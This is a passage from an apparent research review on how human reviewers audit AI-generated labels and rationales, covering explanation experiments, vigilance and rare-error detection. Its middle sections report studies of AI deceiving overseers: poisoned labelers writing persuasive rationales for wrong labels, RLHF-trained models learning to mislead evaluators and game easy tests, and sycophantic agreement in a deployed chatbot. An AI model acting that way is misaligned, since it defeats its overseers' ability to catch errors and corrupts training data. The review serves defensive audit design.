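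The rationales raise accuracy from 80% to 84% but lower the catch rate from 60% to 40%. As with the trusting reviewer in the earlier example, accepting more labels improves accuracy here because few labels are wrong. A developer who wants clean labels might therefore show the rationales, but one who is looking for a compromised labeler would catch a third fewer wrong labels by showing them.

### Adding a reason to a label

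Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran an early large test of this kind, with about 100 crowdworkers in each group. Participants decided whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person, 84% for the reviews and 65% for the LSAT. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw reasons, either highlighted words in the reviews or short written arguments for the LSAT answers.

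People judged 82% of the beer reviews correctly on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the highlights for that answer. Seeing the AI's reasons did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. People who saw the reasons did better when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the reasons lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions but raised it by 5% on the book reviews.

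The researchers suggest that the AI's mistakes on the book reviews were obvious to most people. Participants learned the right answer after every item, so they could notice these mistakes and rely on the AI less. Reviewers in an ordinary audit don't get this feedback, because nobody yet knows which labels are wrong.

Better-written reasons didn't solve the problem. For the LSAT, one of the researchers condensed a preparation book's explanations of the right answers, then wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone and at the same length, so readers couldn't use the quality of the writing to tell which answers were right. For some of the beer reviews, the researchers picked the highlighted phrases by hand. Of the participants who saw these phrases, 70% found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence, but their accuracy didn't improve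 correspondingly. A developer will therefore learn little about whether rationales help reviewers by asking if they like them.

Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels*, studied a situation closer to a labeling audit. People labeled texts without AI, with a language model's label, or with its label and explanation. In one task they decided how two sentences relate logically, such as whether one contradicts the other, and in another they identified a text's stance. On the sentence pairs, people were most accurate when they saw the label and explanation. On stance, the three groups' accuracy didn't differ significantly.

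Megagon Labs reports that people in its study did better with more AI help when the model was right. When the model was wrong, its label made people less accurate, and adding the explanation made no difference. This result is more favorable to explanations than the one on beer reviews and LSAT questions, though the study could have missed a modest drop in the catch rate.

People can accept most of a language model's wrong answers to hard questions even without an explanation to persuade them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw a model's answers without explanations or sources agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers and 67.2% of the right ones. They were also more confident about the wrong answers and spent less time on them. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, and they warn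 that this choice probably explains why participants agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

No published experiment seems to have compared labels from a model released in 2026 with and without rationales. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes in their explanations, which could leave reviewers with fewer clues that a label is wrong.

### An explanation or the evidence itself

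Reviewers could also read the evidence for themselves instead of an AI's account of it. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared the two on claims that people had written from Wikipedia articles in order to fool others. Eighty crowdworkers, 16 in each of five groups, judged 20 claims each. Depending on the group, they saw:

- only the claim
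- the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia
- ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, which it had based on those paragraphs
- both the paragraphs and the explanation
- two explanations by ChatGPT, one for the claim and one against it

The model was GPT-3.5, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims in the test set. The table gives the participants' accuracy.

| What participants saw | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
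|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, the explanation and the paragraphs helped about equally, with 74% and 73% of judgments correct, compared with 59% for the claim alone. People who read the explanation took one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for those who read the paragraphs. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who saw only the claim.

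The right-hand column can be read as a catch rate, because anyone who judges a true-or-false claim correctly when ChatGPT is wrong has disagreed with it. The people who saw only the paragraphs never saw ChatGPT's verdict, so they were in effect relabeling blind with the evidence. At ChatGPT's actual error rate of 22%, they would have disagreed with it on about 28% of claims, and those who saw the explanation on about 18%. An audit that counted disagreements as errors would therefore have overestimated the error rate with the paragraphs and underestimated it with the explanation. But the blind group's disagreements would have been more sensitive to real changes in quality, rising by 0.33 points for each extra percentage point of errors, compared with 0.22 for the group with explanations.

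Since every explanation contained a verdict, the experiment can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the verdict. The participants' comments suggest the reasons had some effect. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially where it quoted Wikipedia, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others said they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT. Participants spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones.

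Some explanations helped people find the mistake. In the group that saw only the explanation, 41% of the successful rejections came from noticing that ChatGPT had contradicted itself. One true claim was that the American statesman Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false but then gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his place of burial as a cemetery in the Bronx, a contradiction that readers could not have noticed from the word "false" alone.

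People also sometimes rejected a correct explanation, most often because of a guess or a half-remembered fact. One participant who had toured Alcatraz thought they remembered hearing about a music room for well-behaved prisoners, and accepted a false claim about it. This kind of mistake resembles the overconfidence of the fact-checkers who worked with GPT-4o.

Adding the explanation to the paragraphs seems to have undone part of the benefit of reading them. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw only the paragraphs. The group that saw both took slightly longer per claim, so they had not skipped the reading. However, each group had only 16 people, and each person saw only four or five claims that ChatGPT got wrong, so the gap could be due to chance.

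Showing people explanations for and against each claim brought the catch rate back up to 56%, but accuracy fell from 87% to 73% on claims where ChatGPT's single verdict would have been right. People had to decide between two fluent arguments, and ChatGPT could invent support for either. For a claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, it produced one explanation that put him third and another that correctly put him fifth. Sometimes ChatGPT failed to produce an argument for the wrong side, which revealed the answer.

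### Longer explanations and confident wording

The quality of the writing can affect reviewers separately from the quality of the reasons. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) describes experiments in which people read language models' explanations and rated how likely the answers were to be correct. The researchers used three levels of explanation length and three levels of uncertainty in the wording.

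People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a reviewer rejects every label they are less than 60% confident in, and longer rationales raise their confidence in every label by ten percentage points. The reviewer will now accept labels they previously rated between 50% and 60%, so they will catch fewer wrong labels and also reject fewer correct ones.

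Uncertain wording in an explanation lowered people's confidence, regardless of which model wrote it or the type of question. Unlike the effect of length, this effect could be useful, provided the model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. If it writes "this is clearly harmless" about every answer, the wording only makes reviewers more willing to accept its mistakes.

The longer explanations also contained more information, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of style. A stricter test would give two groups of reviewers the same facts and quotations, written as smooth prose for one group and as clumsy notes for the other. Nobody seems to have run such a test on AI-generated labels, so we can't say how many errors reviewers miss because the explanation is well written and how many because its reasons seem strong.

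### Reasons that make checking cheaper

Under some conditions, showing reasons does help people catch errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, though not always consciously. In a simplified form, checking is worthwhile when

e × v > k,

where e is the chance that the label is wrong, v is what catching the error is worth to the reviewer, and k is the cost of the check. If one label in 20 is wrong and a catch is worth $1, the check is worth up to 5 cents, or 12 seconds of work at $15 an hour. A reviewer who weighs things this way won't spend two minutes on the source document, but they might spend ten seconds looking up a quotation.

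To test the idea, the researchers asked people to find which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was wrong for one maze in five. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

In small and medium mazes, the drawn path made no reliable difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people accepted wrong exits less often when the path was drawn. Tracing a path through a maze that size is much quicker than solving it from scratch. In the small mazes, people could easily find the exit without help, so the path saved them little time.

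The researchers then gave another group the same paths as written lists of steps, such as "left, up, right". These participants accepted more wrong exits than those who saw the drawn path, and about as many as those who saw no path. Both forms gave the same information, but the list took much more work to follow. For the same reason, a long rationale in a labeling tool may not help reviewers catch wrong labels, even if a patient reader could find the flaw in it.

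In a small follow-up, the part of the path beyond the wall appeared in a different color, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. This shows that people reject errors they can plainly see, but the coloring is hard to copy in an audit, because software that could detect where a rationale went wrong could reject the label without a reviewer.

People also accepted fewer wrong exits when checking had a larger benefit, with each correctly solved maze earning 50 cents instead of one cent. But the bonus in the emissions experiment, which went only to the top 10% of workers, had made no difference.

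Fok and Weld, who both worked on the experiment with beer reviews and LSAT questions, use a similar idea in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) to explain why studies of AI explanations disagree. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that showing how the AI reached the answer is usually not enough. Their table of earlier work has 29 entries, each for one task in one study. In the five entries where the explanation let people verify the answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was true even without explanations.

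The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the studies' results were published, so knowing the outcomes may have influenced which explanations they counted as verifiable. Doing better than either the human or the AI alone is also a different goal from catching errors.

Their clearest illustration compares two explanations that look alike because both highlight part of a text. One accompanies an answer to the question of where Albert Einstein was born. It highlights a statement in a trusted biography that he was born in Ulm, which is enough to confirm the answer. The other supports the verdict that a film review is positive by highlighting its praise for the special effects. But the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, so a reader has to finish the review to discover that the verdict is wrong.

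Rationales from AI judges also differ in how easily a reviewer can check them. Suppose a judge marks a summary of a company's annual report as inaccurate. The judge might quote the summary's statement that profits rose and a statement on page 12 of the report that profits fell. A reviewer can open page 12, confirm that the quote is there and see whether it contradicts the summary. Or the judge might write only that the summary "gives a misleading picture of the company's finances". To check that, the reviewer has to read the report, just as they would without a rationale.

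A single quotation can prove that a summary contains a mistake, but quotations help less when the judge has marked the summary as accurate, because no single sentence can prove that it has no mistakes. Fok and Weld note a similar limit in mazes, where a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that no valid path exists. Rationales with quotations should therefore be more useful for catching unjustified criticism than for catching mistakes that the judge overlooked.

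The fact-checking experiment suggests that citations alone may not make checking quick. For the group that saw both the explanation and the paragraphs, Si and colleagues added citations linking ChatGPT's arguments to the Wikipedia text. But the ten paragraphs ran to about 1,900 words per claim, and these participants still missed more than half of ChatGPT's errors. A reference to one sentence would have been quicker to check, but that sentence would have to contain the relevant evidence. Even the ten paragraphs contained all of the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims.

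### Steady verdicts with changing evidence

In the mazes, a wrong answer always came with a visible flaw, but language models can invent evidence that looks sound to support a verdict. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four models judge AI-written performance reviews and career statements against lists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a performance review stayed within 200 words. Each model gave a verdict and a justification, and answered the same question about the same text 90 times, using the setting that should make its output vary least.

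The verdicts were the same in more than 99% of repetitions, but the justifications often differed. To measure this, Shergadwala grouped similar justifications and calculated what share of the repetitions fell into the largest group. For the word limit on performance reviews, the share averaged 19%. A judge might output a count of 185 words for a text in one run and 192 in another, and rate the text short enough both times. A text has only one correct word count, so if the grouping worked as intended, at least four out of five stated counts must have been wrong.

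The share was as high as 99% when the judges had to find a particular phrase in the text, but fell to about 35% when they had to say whether a career statement was action-oriented. Runs that cite different evidence for a career statement may both be accurate, since one may cite the word "transform" and another the word "lead" from a statement that contains both. Only the conflicting word counts show that a judge must have made something up.

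Shergadwala measured consistency, not accuracy, and didn't test human reviewers. But a precise number looks measured, and few reviewers will count 192 words by hand. Nothing in the justification would alert them either, because 185 and 192 are both under the limit and each reviewer normally sees only one of them. Repeating the judgment and comparing the verdicts wouldn't reveal the problem.

A reviewer who does count the words may find that the text has 170, so the judge's count is wrong but its verdict is right. Fok and Weld warn that people may reject a correct answer because the explanation is bad, which in an audit would be a false alarm. Separate boxes for the label and the rationale would let the reviewer accept one and reject the other. Shergadwala recommends checking word counts with ordinary code, which is exact and doesn't need to give a reason.

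## Justifications written to mislead the reviewer

The rationales in the experiments above misled people by accident, but a compromised labeler could produce rationales designed to mislead. Suppose an attacker has poisoned an AI labeler's training data so that the labeler marks one kind of harmful answer as harmless. If its rationale persuades the reviewer, the reviewer will approve an error that the audit was meant to catch, and the wrong label will enter the training data.

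A model can also learn to persuade reviewers even when no attacker is involved. If developers reward it whenever people approve its output, a convincing wrong answer gets the same reward as a right one. A random audit sample may include few or none of the labels an attacker manipulated. By contrast, a model trained on approval may defend all its mistakes well, so the sample would contain many misleading rationales, but reviewers may not recognize them.

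### Models rewarded for approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the second route. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem. The researchers compared each model's output before and after reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programming task, they imitated a hasty reviewer by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

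Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each reading question and could read the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments, for example $3 instead of $1.50 on a reading question. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs, on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

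| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, the catch rate fell from 59% to 35%. Overall, evaluators approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. Evaluators still used the full three minutes on reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier.

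Before training, the reading model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other within the same argument. After training, its arguments were more consistent, so readers lost the clue that had most often helped people reject ChatGPT's wrong explanations in Si and colleagues' experiment. The evidence it invented was also more believable. The programming model's code became harder to read after training, and wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check such a model may be fooled too.

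The main challenge to this study comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut the stories to about 480 tokens, which by GPT-4o's assessment left too little information to answer 86 to 88% of the questions. The reward models were not given the stories. The reading model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but the reward could still favor convincing arguments. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that the limited information, which their paper had not mentioned, was part of the design because it is realistic for human evaluation.

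Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three setups with a newer model, complete stories and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward by becoming less accurate. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return, so the cut stories can't be the whole explanation. They didn't rerun the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problems.

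They didn't repeat the human study either, so its basic finding that people accepted far more wrong answers from the trained models still stands. But the critique undermines the claim that ordinary training produces such models. Wen and colleagues also found that models trained on a reward for actual correctness misled people far less. The danger is greatest when the reward can't depend on the truth. A developer could recreate that condition by retraining a labeler on the approvals of reviewers who read its rationales but not the source documents.

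Rewarding approval has caused problems in a deployed product. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, after which the chatbot endorsed a user's feeling of being both "god" and a "prophet". *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes how preference data can make models more prone to such agreement. Chandna and colleagues accept that these incentives exist, but point out that the known production cases involved feedback from users, who may reward different things than paid annotators.

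Tools for detecting deliberate sabotage may not detect persuasion that a model has picked up in training. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. Researchers had deliberately trained another model to write flawed programs when its input contained a trigger, and an earlier version of the probe had identified those programs almost perfectly. On Wen and colleagues' own model, the probe did little better than guessing.

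### Explanations for answers known to be wrong

Researchers study deliberate deception by having a model defend an answer they know to be false. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) did this with 1,192 Americans, who rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. A randomly chosen half also saw an explanation by GPT-3. About half of the feedback each person received was deceptive.

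A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and an explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, the reported coefficients are −1.72 for the wrong verdict and −0.72 for the explanation. Explanations made the deception more effective, but the verdict alone accounted for about 70% of the combined effect for both true and false headlines.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. This may be partly because honest feedback more often agreed with what people already thought, which left them less to revise. The trivia items are less reliable than the headlines. For example, the paper treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that it is orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange.

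In a more recent experiment with a newer model and a wider range of questions, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026, *When AI Persuades*) gave 205 people 40 questions each, on subjects from medicine to law, with an AI's answer and explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7. When they said they had relied mainly on the explanation, as they did in about 65% of cases, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (4.53 compared with 4.59). They trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions (3.69 compared with 4.98), but slightly more on hard questions.

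The near-tie between 4.53 and 4.59 understates people's ability to spot errors, because it leaves out those who recognized an error from their own knowledge. Across all questions, right answers scored about 0.37 points higher. No one saw the wrong answers without an explanation, so we can't tell how much trust the explanations added. The experiment also measured trust, whereas a reviewer has to accept or reject a label.

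Explanations for wrong answers were best at preserving people's trust when they resembled sober expert writing. Reviewers told to watch for flattery or emotional language would therefore probably miss the more dangerous cases.

### Who resisted

Reasoning skill gave no clear protection. Danry and colleagues found that higher scores on a cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, didn't significantly reduce the effect of deceptive feedback on headlines. But the test had only three puzzles, so it may have been too crude to detect a modest benefit. People did respond to logic, since belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation didn't support the verdict.

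People seem harder to mislead when they know the answer, but feeling knowledgeable may not protect them. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, people who said they had relied on their own knowledge rated wrong answers 4.47 and right ones 5.76. Yet in Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were more likely to believe it when it was false and came with a deceptive explanation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models had less success arguing for a falsehood when people were already confident of the truth, while people who were unsure found true and false claims equally persuasive. But confidence is a poor guide to who knows the truth, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

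Older and more educated participants in Fan and colleagues' experiment were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People aged 18 to 24 trusted wrong answers only 0.14 points less than right ones, compared with 1.07 points less among those over 64, although the older group was small. This fits the earlier experiments in which younger crowdworkers and teachers missed more errors.

Neither experiment tested a warning. Danry and colleagues told participants about the deception only afterwards. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, three-quarters of the answers were wrong, but average trust fell only from 4.9 to 4.5 over the session. Without being told the right answers, participants learned little from being misled repeatedly. A specific warning that some rationales may be deceptive could work better than the general AI notices in Gallegos and colleagues' study, or it could make reviewers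 reject more correct labels.

### Long conversations and short rationales

Current models can be more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for policy positions in online chats. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI systems moved listeners' agreement 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had prepared and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

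Much of the AI's advantage came from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it only tied with debaters they had coached, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

A rationale beside a label might be only 50 words long and can't respond to the reader, whereas even the restricted AI wrote about 350 words in an average conversation and could answer objections. Listeners were also forming opinions on policy, while reviewers usually have instructions and the item to judge by. So we can't use the 4.6 points to predict how many wrong labels reviewers would accept.

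Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). The effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that should give a developer little reassurance, because a rationale only has to persuade a reviewer until they click "approve".

### From the experiments to an audit

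A misleading rationale can defeat an audit only if the labeler writes one. Fan and colleagues list data poisoning as a possible route to such rationales, but they prompted an ordinary model to defend wrong answers, and Danry and colleagues did much the same. A poisoned labeler might learn to give the wrong label without learning to defend it, and its rationale might then reveal the error. But language models readily justify whatever verdict they are given, and GPT-3 could already do so convincingly, at least after researchers selected its better attempts.

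To be misled, the reviewer must then rely on the rationale despite having the evidence, and this is the least certain step. People judging headlines had only their memory to check against. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the passage, but at an ordinary reading speed they could have read only about a fifth of its 5,000 tokens in three minutes. A reviewer can read a short chat exchange in full, and may give the wording of a harmful answer more weight than any excuse for it. Labels on long reports, programs or specialist questions are more vulnerable to misleading rationales.

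Finally, reviewers must miss enough of the manipulated labels. If each has an independent chance c of being caught, the chance of catching at least one of k is

1 − (1 − c)<sup>k</sup>.

In the first row of Wen and colleagues' table, the chance of catching a single manipulated label falls from 59% before training to 35% after. At those rates, the chance of catching at least one of five manipulated labels in a sample falls from 99% to 88%. Misleading rationales therefore matter most when few labels are manipulated. Even catching one may not expose the attack, because a single rejected label looks like an ordinary mistake unless someone investigates why the labeler made it.

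None of these experiments had paid reviewers check a poisoned labeler's labels alongside the rationales it wrote. The experiments make the threat plausible, but the size of the effect in a real audit is unknown.

### Withholding or checking the rationale

The simplest defense is to hide the rationale. Reviewers would no longer see the self-contradictions that sometimes expose an honest mistake, but a capable attacker would avoid those anyway. In the headline experiment, however, hiding the explanation would have removed only about 30% of the deceptive effect, because people would still have seen the verdict, which blind relabeling also hides.

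Developers could instead show only evidence that reviewers or software can check. Fan and colleagues suggest that software verify every number and citation in an explanation and flag or block those it can't confirm, though they didn't test this. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with almost 77,000 people in which the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This gives some reason for optimism, because if persuasive explanations also contain more false claims, fact-checking will have more errors to catch.

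Fact-checking won't catch a misleading selection of facts. Wen and colleagues' reading model sometimes supported a wrong answer with real fragments of the passage, which would have passed an automated quotation check. Their programming evaluators could run the code, which is even stronger evidence, but the wrong programs worked on the cases they thought to try. Checks work better when the labeler can't predict them. A developer might have software search the item for passages that count against the label, so that the labeler doesn't choose all of the evidence.

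### Adding an opposing argument

Another response is to have a second model argue against the first. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method, called debate, in 2018 as a way to supervise capable AI systems. Two models defend opposing answers, and a person or weaker model judges between them. This is meant to let the honest side point out what the dishonest side has invented or left out.

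Whether debate helps a judge has depended on what the judge can see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't read. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports in its review of earlier work that debate between stronger models helped weaker judges in that setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. In later experiments where debaters had no such advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting judges answer directly. A reviewer who can read the whole item is in the same position as the judges in those later experiments, while one who has three minutes for a long document is closer to the judge who couldn't read the text.

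Carro and colleagues tested debate on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over three rounds, in turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, right or wrong, and judges could question it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

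The single advocate resembles a labeler that gives a rationale, so the comparison favors adding an opponent. But the percentages are consistent with groups of only about 90 and 80 judges, and the nine-point gap between the final scores could be due to chance. The debate group also started lower and had more room to improve. Even after a debate, more than 40% of judgments were wrong.

Weaker models were not a dependable substitute for human judges. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop wasn't statistically significant.

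Most labels in an audit are correct, so the opponent would usually have to argue against a correct label, which can lead reviewers to reject it. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who saw explanations for and against each claim caught more of ChatGPT's errors than those who saw a single explanation, but they also rejected more of its correct verdicts. Letting the opponent concede when it finds no real objection should reduce these false alarms. The opponent should also come from a different developer, so that the same poisoned data is less likely to have corrupted both models.

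## Experiments on attention when errors are rare

An AI labeler can be hard to check because it is nearly always right. A reviewer who checks 60 labels an hour sees 12 wrong ones an hour if the labeler is wrong 20% of the time, but only one about every 100 minutes if it is wrong 1% of the time. For the $15-an-hour reviewer in the earlier example, a check that is worth 12 seconds of work when one label in 20 is wrong is worth less than 2.5 seconds when one in 100 is wrong.

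Psychologists have found that people miss more when a session is long, when they supervise a machine whose reliability never changes, and when what they are looking for is rare. Each would appear in an audit as a low catch rate, but they have different causes and remedies.

### Detection over a long session

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more signals from German submarines the longer they had been on watch. The Royal Air Force asked for research on the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth published his results in 1948. In the main experiment, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second, and reported whenever it skipped a step. The pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or on about 1% of the steps.

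According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book from the US National Academies, detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session and then more slowly for the rest of it. In later studies, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

A half-hour break restored performance completely. A telephone message after an hour, encouraging people to try harder, also improved it sharply. It didn't help to warn them to expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a "danger zone".

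Mackworth's participants had to notice a brief signal, whereas a wrong label stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, and many reviewers set their own pace. People miss fewer signals when the signals stay visible longer or events arrive more slowly, so label review should suffer less from wandering attention than Mackworth's clock task did. But a reviewer whose mind wanders during a long answer can still approve its label without having taken in the answer.

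Researchers still disagree about what causes the decline. People may become worse at telling signals from other events, or they may demand more evidence before reporting a signal. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of about 75 years of research, describes support for both explanations. In 1978, A. Craig analyzed 30 published studies and argued that people expect too many signals at first, then report fewer to match the true number.

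In a 2016 experiment by Thomson and colleagues, people watched a series of words and had to respond to the names of four-legged animals. Some of the other words named animals without four legs. Over time, people became more reluctant to respond but no worse at telling the two kinds of animal apart. In 2021, however, McCarley and Yamani found that people became more reluctant to respond, became less able to detect signals, and had more lapses in which they failed to respond at all. The review concludes that no single explanation will cover every case.

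### A machine whose reliability never changes

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how 40 people supervised automation during four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator. In the main task, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges and corrected faults. When the software missed a fault, they were supposed to correct it themselves. The software's reliability either stayed the same or switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose software had constant reliability caught substantially fewer of the missed faults than people whose software varied in reliability.

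*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) is an earlier, more detailed report on a 24-person experiment with this design. Every ten-minute block contained 16 faults. At high reliability, the software corrected 14 and left two for the person, and at low reliability it corrected nine and left seven. People were soon catching more than 80% of the faults left to them when reliability alternated, but their catch rate stayed low when it was constant.

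Surprisingly, whether the constant reliability was high or low made no significant difference. The experiment therefore shows that software with constant reliability makes people more complacent, but not that more accurate software does. With 24 people split among four conditions, it could easily have missed a moderate effect of accuracy. The software was also far less reliable than a good AI labeler, since even the better version missed one fault in eight.

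The instructions probably contributed to the inattention. The researchers told participants to focus on steering and fuel because software would be monitoring the gauges, although they warned that it was not completely reliable. When people in the 1993 study had only the gauges to monitor, they detected the software's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. A reviewer who checks labels between other duties is therefore more like the complacent participants than a reviewer who only checks labels is.

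### Rare targets in plain view

People also miss rare things that stay in view. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had participants look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

A leading explanation is that people who seldom find a target demand more evidence before deciding that something is one, and give up the search sooner. A reviewer of a long chatbot answer could likewise dismiss a doubtful sentence as probably fine, or stop reading before reaching it.

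Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared how people performed when targets were rare (usually in 2 to 5% of images) and when about half of the images had one. Rarity made people more reluctant to report a target, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but had no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from other objects. Professionals such as radiologists did not differ reliably from novices. The true increase in reluctance may be smaller, because small studies had the most extreme results and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

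People don't always miss more targets when targets are rare. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. This suggests that reviewers would still notice an obvious error after hundreds of correct labels.

Some kinds of target can be rare even when targets in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognize. Still, reviewers who are good at catching an AI labeler's common mistakes could miss most of the few labels that an attacker has manipulated.

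### Why a careful reviewer catches fewer rare errors

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate skill from caution, shows how even a fully alert reviewer can catch a smaller share of wrong labels when they are rare. Suppose a reviewer reads an item and forms an impression, x, of how wrong its label looks. Across items, x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for right labels and on 2 for wrong ones. The reviewer's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which is 2 in this example.

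The curves overlap, so the reviewer needs a threshold t and flags a label when x is above it. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, then

catch rate = Φ(2 − t) and false-alarm rate = Φ(−t).

A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should flag a label when it is more likely to be wrong than right. Before reading, the odds that it is wrong are e/(1 − e), where e is the prevalence. The impression x multiplies those odds by the height of the "wrong" curve at x divided by the height of the "right" curve, which works out to exp(2x − 2). The label is more likely wrong than right when

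exp(2x − 2) × e/(1 − e) > 1.

Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the threshold:

t = 1 + ½ ln((1 − e)/e).

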